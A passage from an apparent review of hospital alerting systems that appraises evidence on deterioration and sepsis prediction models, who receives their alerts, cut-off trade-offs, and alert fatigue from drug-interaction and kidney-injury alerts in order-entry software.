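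Such a trial would also need to measure the work that monitoring saves. In Cleveland, North Carolina, Amsterdam and London, nurses continued their usual manual checks, so the alerts added to their work. In the rollout described in *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*, however, several units lengthened the gap between overnight checks from four hours to between six and eight, and saved about four hours of work per nursing shift. That would be enough time to answer 120 alerts at two minutes each. But nurses taking blood pressure also see whether a patient is pale, confused or in pain, and nurses in the review *Nurses’ experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards* reported that continuous monitoring could reduce their contact with patients.

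## Hospital warning models: who is alerted and when

The heart failure trials suggested that home monitoring helps more when someone reads the data promptly and can act on them. Hospitals must likewise decide who receives alerts from warning models, and when. These models estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate in the next few hours. They combine many readings and send an alert when the risk passes a cut-off, whereas an ordinary monitor alarm usually reacts to one reading. The alert may go to the patient's own nurse, to a remote nurse who checks it first, or to a rapid response team, critical care staff who see deteriorating patients on ordinary wards.

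### From many readings to one score

Nurses can work out the simplest scores by hand. NEWS2, the standard score in the English health service, gives 0 to 3 points to each of six measurements, including breathing rate and level of consciousness. A total of 7 or more triggers an emergency response. A patient whose breathing is always fast can score highly for days without getting worse.

Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, describe a model that their hospital in Wigan built to avoid this. The software takes vital signs, laboratory results and details such as age, and fills most gaps with the last known value. For many of the vital signs it also works out the lowest or highest value in the past 12 hours, or the change over that time. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

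score = (weight 1 × measurement 1) + (weight 2 × measurement 2) + …

The weights come from the records of 32,787 earlier patients. A large weight means that a change in that measurement often came shortly before a patient died or went to intensive care, once the other measurements were taken into account.

Trends can reveal a problem that no single reading shows. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a patient whose heart rate climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours (interview in Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). An alarm set at 130 would not sound, but a model that includes the trend could raise the patient's score by the third reading.

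The weights can also reflect how staff behave. In the Wigan model, greater age and frailty lowered the score. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the model counted transfers to intensive care as deterioration, and doctors are less likely to transfer very frail patients there. The model may therefore rank a frail patient below a fitter one who is equally ill.

### What the cut-off trades away

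Joshi and colleagues chose two cut-offs, amber at 50 and red at 80, and compared them with NEWS2 in 2,625 new patients. The table applies their published sensitivity and positive predictive value to 100 deteriorations, as if each one could lead to a single alert:

| Cut-off | Flagged | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, red | 14 | 86 | 9 | 60% |
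| Model, amber | 20 | 80 | 24 | 45% |
| NEWS2 of 9 or more | 18 | 82 | 60 | 23% |
| NEWS2 of 8 or more | 27 | 73 | 115 | 19% |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38 | 62 | 200 | 16% |

Lowering the NEWS2 cut-off from 9 to 8 adds about six false alerts for each extra deterioration flagged, and lowering it from 8 to 7 adds about eight. The researchers scored individual predictions instead of patients, so a ward would see different totals, but the trade-off would be similar.

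The paper emphasises that 60% of red alerts were true, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at 7 or more. Much of that gap comes from the stricter cut-off for red alerts. Amber alerts and a NEWS2 of 9 or more flag about the same number of deteriorations, so comparing those two is fairer. The model still does better, with 24 false alerts against 60 for NEWS2. The abstract calls the sensitivity of the model and NEWS2 "comparable", which is hard to reconcile with sensitivities of 14% and 38%.

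When the team extended the test to September 2025, the share of alerts that were true fell to 39% for red, 29% for amber and 11% for NEWS2. Deterioration was slightly rarer in the longer period, which explains part of the fall.

The best cut-off depends on how staff must respond to an alert. A hospital can tolerate many false alerts if a nurse only has to glance at the chart, but not if three critical care staff have to leave their own patients. Joshi and colleagues suggest using amber alerts to prompt closer monitoring and red alerts to trigger an emergency response. They also recommend keeping NEWS2 alongside the model, which makes sense because red alerts alone would miss most deteriorations.

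### The Epic sepsis model, old and new

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. The best-known model for predicting sepsis comes from Epic, whose record system had 42% of the American acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

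In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic disputed the findings. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins, and the researchers considered Epic's definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise. The tool used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the infection.

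Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trains it on each hospital's past patients using a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Given one visit with sepsis and one without, the new version gave the visit with sepsis the higher score 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version.

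The 2021 results are therefore out of date for hospitals that have switched, but many have not. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

Wong and colleagues set the cut-off in each health system so that the new version would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Per 1,000 visits, their figures work out roughly as follows:

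| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Caught | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| Missed | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |
| Flagged without sepsis | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |

Copying another hospital's cut-off could be a serious mistake. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have had fewer false alerts but caught well under 60% of its cases. Michigan's results also overstate the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model does not give them a usable score. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases.

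The figures above count each patient once, but the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the cut-off came within four hours of the onset of sepsis. If the software sent an alert for every high score, staff would check 24 to 69 alerts to find one such case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies report only the count by patient, which hides this burden. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert. However, a patient who was well at the first alert could become septic during the silence.

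### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, keeps most false alerts from reaching ward staff by having nurses at a remote centre screen them first. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor calculates the risk that each ward patient in its northern Californian hospitals will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. When the system issues an alert, a remote nurse reviews the patient's record and, if concerned, phones a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and talks to the doctor.

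Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the system as 19 hospitals introduced it in turn between 2016 and 2019. About 8% of 548,838 hospital stays reached the cut-off. Of these high-risk patients, 15.8% died within 30 days where the system was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not yet in use. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

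The study counted all patients who reached the cut-off, whether or not anyone responded, so its results include any patients whose alerts the remote nurses wrongly dismissed. However, the researchers did not randomise the order in which hospitals joined, and care may have improved for other reasons over those years. The programme also brought new staff and procedures. Nobody tested the model without the remote nurses, or gave the same nurses a simple score such as NEWS2, so the study can't show how much the model contributed.

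### TREWS and prompt confirmation

TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University, sends its alerts to the clinicians already treating the patient. A clinician opens the alert, sees which findings triggered it, and records whether they suspect sepsis. If they do, the software helps them order treatment. The benefit therefore depends on a clinician opening the alert promptly.

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, software that alerts clinicians to possible sepsis, at five hospitals that monitored about 590,000 patients. A companion paper found that the software identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, a high share for a hospital warning system.

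The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the others.

This is evidence that prompt recognition is associated with survival, but weaker evidence that TREWS improved survival. All of these patients had alerts, so the analysis had no comparison group without them. Clinicians may also confirm sepsis sooner when the signs and treatment are clear, and later when a patient has several illnesses that are hard to tell apart. The researchers adjusted for how sick patients were, but a record may not show how hard a case was to diagnose. One of the researchers, Suchi Saria, founded the company that sells the system.

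### CONCERN and nurses' charting

Nurses often sense that something is wrong before the vital signs change much. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes how they may notice that a patient looks paler or seems slightly confused. The CONCERN warning model looks for signs of that worry in the patient's record. If a nurse measures vital signs more often than the schedule requires, or adds comments to the readings, the patient's risk score rises. Staff see the result as a green, yellow or red marker.

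CONCERN was tested in the best-designed study of any of these systems. Researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the score or provide usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also went home sooner, but were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care. These extra transfers may have saved lives by getting patients there in time.

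A fall in deaths of about two-fifths is surprisingly large for a coloured marker, and the estimate is based on only roughly 450 deaths. Staff also knew which units had the score, which may have made them more watchful. Another trial should test the result, preferably in hospitals where nurses are short of time. A nurse with too many patients may worry about one but have no time to take extra readings, so the score could miss patients on the wards that most need help.

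CONCERN shows a colour instead of sending a message, so it has no alert rate comparable with those of the other models. It probably interrupts staff less, but someone has to look at the screen to see the warning.

### Scores that call the response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends its most urgent alerts straight to the rapid response team. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 0 to 100 based on vital signs, lab results, age and nurses' assessments. When a score reaches 60, team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert. The group chose to alert the response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor to limit paperwork and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

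Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains that the software sends no message for a high score if the patient is already receiving intensive care, has chosen comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

In July 2026, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published results in *NEJM AI* for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the group's hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the patients' death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, and that the adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

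That is about 122 more calls and 45 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. If the extra calls explained the whole fall in deaths, the team would have prevented one death for fewer than three extra calls, which seems implausible. The alerts may also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have seen anyway. Because the study compared patients before and after the change, other improvements in care could have contributed. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages.

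In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores at seven hospitals. The Epic index ranked patients slightly less accurately than NEWS2, which is free. If the New Jersey result holds up, a mediocre score may still help when it reaches people who can act on it.

A Californian hospital tested the same index with a stronger design. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), alerts went to the nurse and doctor together, and both then followed a shared procedure. The Hospitalist reports that the study included 9,938 patients and used a cut-off score of 65. The researchers compared patients just above the cut-off with those just below it. Patients who score 64 and 66 are probably much alike, except that staff get an alert for the second, so a sudden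 difference in outcomes at 65 is likely to come from the alert and the procedure. The risk of a rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest was about 10 percentage points lower just above the cut-off, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 20. The result applies only to patients near the cut-off and is weak evidence for those with much higher scores, such as 90.

This study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey researchers saw more calls as a sign that the system was working. Both can be right, because an early conversation between nurse and doctor might make a call unnecessary, while a call might save a patient whose decline nobody had noticed. Calls and transfers are therefore hard to interpret unless a study also reports deaths.

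### Two Korean studies of cardiac arrest

Researchers in South Korea have conducted two studies of DeepCARS, a model that predicts cardiac arrest within 24 hours using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. Employees of VUNO, which makes the model, took part in both.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,627 admissions to one university hospital in 2023. The software raised an alert in 2,906 of them, or 8%. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours of the first alert in 1,409 of these admissions. Patients had a cardiac arrest on the ward in 1.06% of those 1,409 admissions, compared with 2.07% of the other 1,497. After adjustment, the risk was 46% lower in the group with a response.

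Grouping patients by whether staff responded can produce this result even if responding has no effect. A patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert, before anyone has come, can be counted as having had no response. Patients can be counted as having had a response only if they last long enough for someone to see them.

Suppose 2,000 patients have alerts, staff intend to see half of them, and 20 patients in each half will have an arrest whether or not staff respond. If 6 of the 20 arrests in the half that staff intended to see happen before staff arrive, those 6 patients would be counted as having had no response. The results would then show 14 arrests among 994 patients with a response and 26 among 1,006 without one. The risk would appear about 46% lower with a response, as in the Korean study, even though the response had no effect. The Korean study had only 15 arrests in one group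 and 31 in the other, so moving eight patients would erase the difference.

The study's survival curves make this problem worse. They measure survival from the response in one group and from the alert in the other, so the first group's curve leaves out the dangerous wait between alert and response.

The two groups also differed in other ways. The response team worked only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, about a third of the week, and many patients without a response were admitted when it was off duty. The patients without a response may have done worse because fewer staff of any kind were around. They were also older and had worse vital signs on admission, although their NEWS scores at the time of the alert were slightly better. Park and colleagues adjusted for age, admission score and day of the week, but could not collect data on patients' other illnesses. They also report that the response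 team reviewed all patients with alerts, which makes it less clear how the groups differed.

Above all, the study can't show what would have happened without the software, because every patient had an alert and it compared only answered alerts with unanswered ones. Researchers could avoid this by randomly hiding some alerts and comparing all patients whose alerts were shown, answered or not, with all those whose alerts were hidden. A randomised trial of DeepCARS at several hospitals is under way.

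In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared 70,933 admissions before three smaller hospitals introduced DeepCARS with 93,828 afterwards, rather than grouping patients by response. The hospitals had no rapid response teams and added no staff. Nurses and doctors could see the score next to the vital signs and did not have to respond in any set way.

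Cardiac arrests on the ward fell from about 14 to 12 per 10,000 admissions, an adjusted reduction of 21% (95% confidence interval 4% to 35%), and deaths in hospital fell by 15%. This study provides better evidence than the first because it includes patients whose alerts nobody answered. But the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year, and the earlier period included South Korea's largest COVID-19 wave, in early 2022. When the researchers matched patients by hospital and year, only the fall in deaths remained significant.

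It is also unclear how the software would have saved lives. Patients with alerts received critical care about 16 hours sooner and stronger antibiotics about 3 hours sooner, but neither difference was statistically significant. If later work shows that treatment did not start earlier, something other than the alerts probably explains much of the improvement.

### Does it matter who gets the alert?

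These studies sent alerts to different people, but they also changed other things:

| Study | Who got the alert | Comparison | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurses, then response team | Hospitals still waiting for the system | Extra staff, new procedures |
| Adams and colleagues (TREWS) | Treating clinicians | Prompt confirmation or none | Help with ordering treatment |
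| CONCERN trial | Ward staff, as a colour | Randomised units | No separate screening team |
| Nahass and colleagues | Response team | Before and after | Training, alerts in the record |
| Californian study of the Epic index | Nurse and doctor together | Just above or below the cut-off | Shared procedure |
| Park and colleagues | Ward staff and response team | Answered or unanswered alerts | Training, no extra staff |
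| Kim and colleagues | Ward nurses and doctors | Before and after | Training, no extra staff |

None of these studies randomly varied who received the same alert. The closest comparison comes from two randomised trials at a hospital in St Louis. Bailey and colleagues (2013) sent alerts to a nurse on the patient's ward, which did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Kollef and colleagues (2014) then sent similar alerts to the rapid response team. Again, deaths and transfers hardly changed, but patients went home about a day earlier. This slightly favours the response team, though the second trial had only 571 patients and the two trials took place at different times.

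*AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients at Mount Sinai. For some patients, the software sent alerts to their nurses and doctors or to a response team. For the others, it created alerts but did not send them. Patients whose staff received the alerts were 43% more likely to get a higher level of care and were less likely to die. The study was not randomised, and it tested whether sending alerts helps, so it doesn't show who should get them.

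*Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) pooled studies in which alerts went beyond the bedside nurse. Cardiac arrests were 40% less common with these systems, but this figure comes from two before-and-after studies. Deaths were 20% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 18 studies in the review were randomised.

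The case for sending alerts to a particular role therefore rests mostly on reasoning. A remote nurse can check the record without leaving anyone's bedside, while the patient's own nurse knows whether he has just walked back from the bathroom. A response team can start treatment that neither nurse could order. In the Swedish emergency departments described earlier, each person assumed that somebody else would answer, which suggests that an alert should at least be assigned to a named person.

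### When nobody answers

An alert that reaches only one person fails if that person is busy. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* compares this with safety-critical industries, which add backups so that one failure does not make the whole system fail. A hospital could do the same by sending an unanswered alert to a second nurse and then to the response team. The system in the North Carolina trial did something similar, but the trial did not compare it with alerts sent to only one nurse, so it could not show whether the backup helped.

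In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) tested software on two British wards that sent abnormal vital signs directly to the response team, without relying on a ward nurse to raise the alarm. Notifications rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263, and deaths fell from 173 to 147. The rise in notifications suggests that staff had not been calling the team for some patients who met the criteria. But this was another before-and-after study, and it tested automatic calls for everyone rather than a backup for unanswered calls.

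To test escalation itself, researchers would have to use the same first alert on every ward, then randomise wards to either pass unanswered alerts to a second person or leave them with the first recipient. None of these studies did this. Such a trial should also count how often the second person arrives after the first has already dealt with the problem, because each of these visits takes staff away from other patients.

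### Alerts that arrive in time to act

An alert can come too late or too early to be useful. Among the cases it caught at the four American health systems, the new Epic sepsis model reached its cut-off a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. At the low end, a doctor who takes an hour to reach the patient would gain little. In Wigan, 82% of red alerts that preceded a deterioration came within 24 hours of it, compared with 43% for NEWS2. An alert four days ahead may be correct, but a nurse who examines the patient then may find nothing to treat.

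An alert also has to reach someone who is on duty and able to act. At Park's hospital, an alert went out on a Saturday, when the response team was off duty. It would have been more useful to send it to the doctor on call, or to have the team review waiting alerts first thing on Monday for patients who were still stable.

Hospitals can also match alerts to what staff can handle by silencing repeats. Duke's hospitals refresh their risk score every 20 minutes but wait six hours after each page before sending another about the same patient. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says this also allows time for new data to arrive. At one hospital, a single charge nurse on the response team received about nine pages a day, which is manageable if each takes 15 minutes. A six-hour silence is risky for patients who get worse quickly, but a hospital could reduce that risk by allowing a new page when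 the score rises sharply.

No study in this group compared the same alert sent at different times. The New Jersey and Duke hospitals chose six hours and Wong's simulation used eight, but their results don't show which is safer.

### What a screening team costs

A remote nurse saves ward staff time by doing the checking for them, but the hospital has to pay for that work. One post staffed day and night needs 168 hours of work a week, or about five nurses working 36 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A group of 19 hospitals can share that cost, but a small hospital would struggle to pay it alone. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate of more than US$1 million over five years to run a rapid response system in a medium-sized American hospital. That is about $200,000 a year, too little for five full-time nurses, so the estimate probably assumes some of the team have other duties.

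The screening nurses' workload depends on the alert cut-off. If 8% of stays trigger an alert, as at Kaiser Permanente, and each review takes an assumed ten minutes, nurses would spend about 13 hours on reviews for every 1,000 stays. Repeat alerts would add to that total. If the hospital lowered its cut-off to catch more patients, the remote nurses would screen out most of the extra false alerts, so a screening team is most valuable where missed patients are the main worry. The response team would still have to visit every patient the nurses were unsure about.

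Screening also adds a delay and another chance for error. A ten-minute delay matters little when a model predicts 12 hours ahead, but it would be far too long for a patient whose heart has just stopped. A hospital with a remote team would still need bedside alarms for sudden emergencies and a way to check what happened to patients whose alerts the remote nurses dismissed.

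## Alerts shown to clinicians placing orders

When a doctor prescribes a drug or orders a test, the software can warn of a problem, such as an allergy or a dangerous interaction with another drug. These alerts are easier to study than bedside alarms because the record system logs each one, along with who saw it and what they clicked. The system can also randomly show an alert for some patients and hide it for others, while still logging the hidden ones, so researchers can test whether showing the alert helped patients.

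### What an override means

A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it and carrying on with the original plan. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice, so a high override rate does not necessarily mean that most alerts are wrong. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. In 33% of the overrides, the physicians said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, most of the overrides followed the alert's advice.

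Other overrides are mistakes, but estimates of how many vary widely. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports that clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts of many kinds, and that only about half of these overrides were appropriate. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug-safety alerts in 2014, about 5.5 million of them (one in ten) inappropriately. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, the doctor was already managing the problem or the alert was irrelevant to the patient.

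The same alert can also be useful for one patient and not for another. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians accepted 96% of the alerts for patients who had not used such a drug before, but only 40% for those who had. They may have reasoned that the earlier users tolerated the drug, or they may have been reluctant to change an existing prescription, and the log would look the same either way.

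### Repeated reminders in New York

Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at a network of New York health centres. The software had shown them 326,000 drug alerts and about 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder. At that rate, if a clinician who sees three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, one who sees five would accept about 10%. The first would act on 0.6 reminders per visit and the second on about 0.5. If the extra reminders caused the drop in acceptance, adding them would slightly reduce the amount of recommended care that patients receive.

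About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. For each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. They overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it.

The researchers wanted to know whether clinicians were overloaded with uninformative messages or had become desensitised, meaning they responded less to an alert the longer they had been seeing it. Of the six new reminders they followed, only the one for flu vaccination started with a high acceptance rate that then fell, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and these clinicians already received thousands of reminders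 a year, so they might have stopped paying attention before the new ones arrived. Evidence from other alerts is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Acceptance of the painkiller alerts, however, stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024.

The New York study could not show that repetition caused the overrides. A doctor who rejects a reminder is likely to see it again, so rejections could cause repeats as well as result from them. Patients with several illnesses may also trigger more reminders and leave doctors less time for each. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts to see which overrides were justified.

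They found no link between alert acceptance and workload, but they measured workload by the number of patients and visits per year. A part-time doctor with few visits a year can still be rushed during any one of them, so this result is weak evidence on whether time pressure affects acceptance.

A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a British study that comes closer to a dose-response test. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses and relied partly on their own reports, so neither 10 nor 20 alerts is a measured threshold for overload.

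### Ranking alerts by severity

If clinicians struggle to pick out the important alerts, software could make those alerts look or behave differently. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other did not. The researchers reviewed 71,350 alerts from 2004 and 2005:

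| Severity of interaction | Accepted at hospital with ranking | Accepted at hospital without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

*Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide by one of the study's co-authors, notes that the most severe alerts were hard stops, which block an order. The 100% figure therefore does not show that doctors paid more attention. The moderate alerts are more informative because they were not hard stops. Acceptance of moderate alerts was almost three times as high at the hospital with ranking, but the two hospitals may also have differed in their patients, staff and prescribing habits.

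*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital where removing the less severe alerts had a smaller effect. Among orders that triggered a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 in the five months before the change to 4,461 in the five months after, and the share that clinicians accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, although a drop in alert fatigue should have raised both.

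The acceptance rate could have risen from 2.1% to 3.9% without any change in clinicians' behaviour. Suppose they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. With 4,461 severe and 14,756 intermediate alerts, they would have accepted 2.1% overall, and removing the intermediate alerts would have raised the rate to 3.9%. The number of accepted interaction alerts also fell from 398 to 175, and the study did not measure whether this harmed anyone.

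A randomised trial in nine intensive care units gives better evidence for selective alerts. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that staff gave patients 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software warned only of high-risk interactions. This outcome is more useful than the acceptance rate because it concerns the drugs patients received. However, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which reviewed studies from 1990 to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven.

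### A kidney alert and unexplained deaths

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. Hospital staff often miss it, so an alert might help. The ELAIA-1 trial, reported in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opened the record. Clinicians who indicated whether they agreed with the diagnosis did not see it again for 48 hours. The pop-up linked to a list of suggested tests but gave no advice specific to the patient.

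Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had got worse, received dialysis or died. The alert would have looked mildly successful if the researchers had measured only how clinicians responded. Clinicians recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with alerts, compared with 63% of those without, and ordered an intravenous drip for 38.4%, compared with 34.8%.

Deaths within 14 days differed between the teaching and non-teaching hospitals:

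| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six hospitals | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, the risk of death was 82% higher with alerts (95% confidence interval 22% to 172%). After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, it was 58% higher (8% to 131%). They had planned to compare individual hospitals but grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. At the teaching hospitals, the death rate was lower with alerts, but not statistically significantly, which also fits chance variation around no effect. On the other hand, 8.6% of similar patients at the non-teaching hospitals had died in the two years before the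 trial, the same as in the group without alerts, so the death rate in the group with alerts was the unusual one.

Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause but did not find one. Too much intravenous fluid can harm patients, but differences in fluid treatment did not explain the deaths. Neither did the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts in the record, so the trial does not support alert fatigue as the explanation. The pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more important care or led them to give unnecessary treatment for fear of legal trouble. Larger teaching hospitals may also have safeguards that catch the resulting mistakes. The trial did not test these possibilities directly.

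The timing may have made the alert less useful. It appeared when clinicians opened the record, perhaps to check a blood test, not when they were choosing a treatment that could affect the kidneys. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described dismissing this kind of alert because they had opened the chart "with a very specific goal". A second trial, ELAIA-2, tied its alert more closely to a specific decision by using it for kidney patients taking certain kinds of drugs. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024) cites both trials as reasons to doubt that such alerts reduce deaths.

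### The warfarin stop

Patients taking warfarin to prevent blood clots are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial that began at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006. The researchers randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians. Half got an alert that blocked any order combining the drugs, and the rest got a warning call from a pharmacist, which was the existing policy. Clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

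A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful after 57% of the alerts shown, compared with 13.5% of the hidden alerts in the other group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because four of the 52 patients whose orders the alert had blocked (about one in 13) missed or waited for treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one and three days for warfarin. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half of the clinicians. According to Penn Medicine, the delays harmed none of the four patients, and the hospitals went back to having pharmacists call.

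The trial's measure of success would have included a doctor who gave up on an urgently needed antibiotic, so it could not distinguish good responses from dangerous ones. The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays, because it made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but not for those who urgently needed warfarin. The researchers did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so the trial does not show that the alert did more harm than good. But the trial does show why the 100% acceptance in Paterno's study is not reassuring by itself, since some of those patients may have needed both drugs.

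### Alerts that wait to be read

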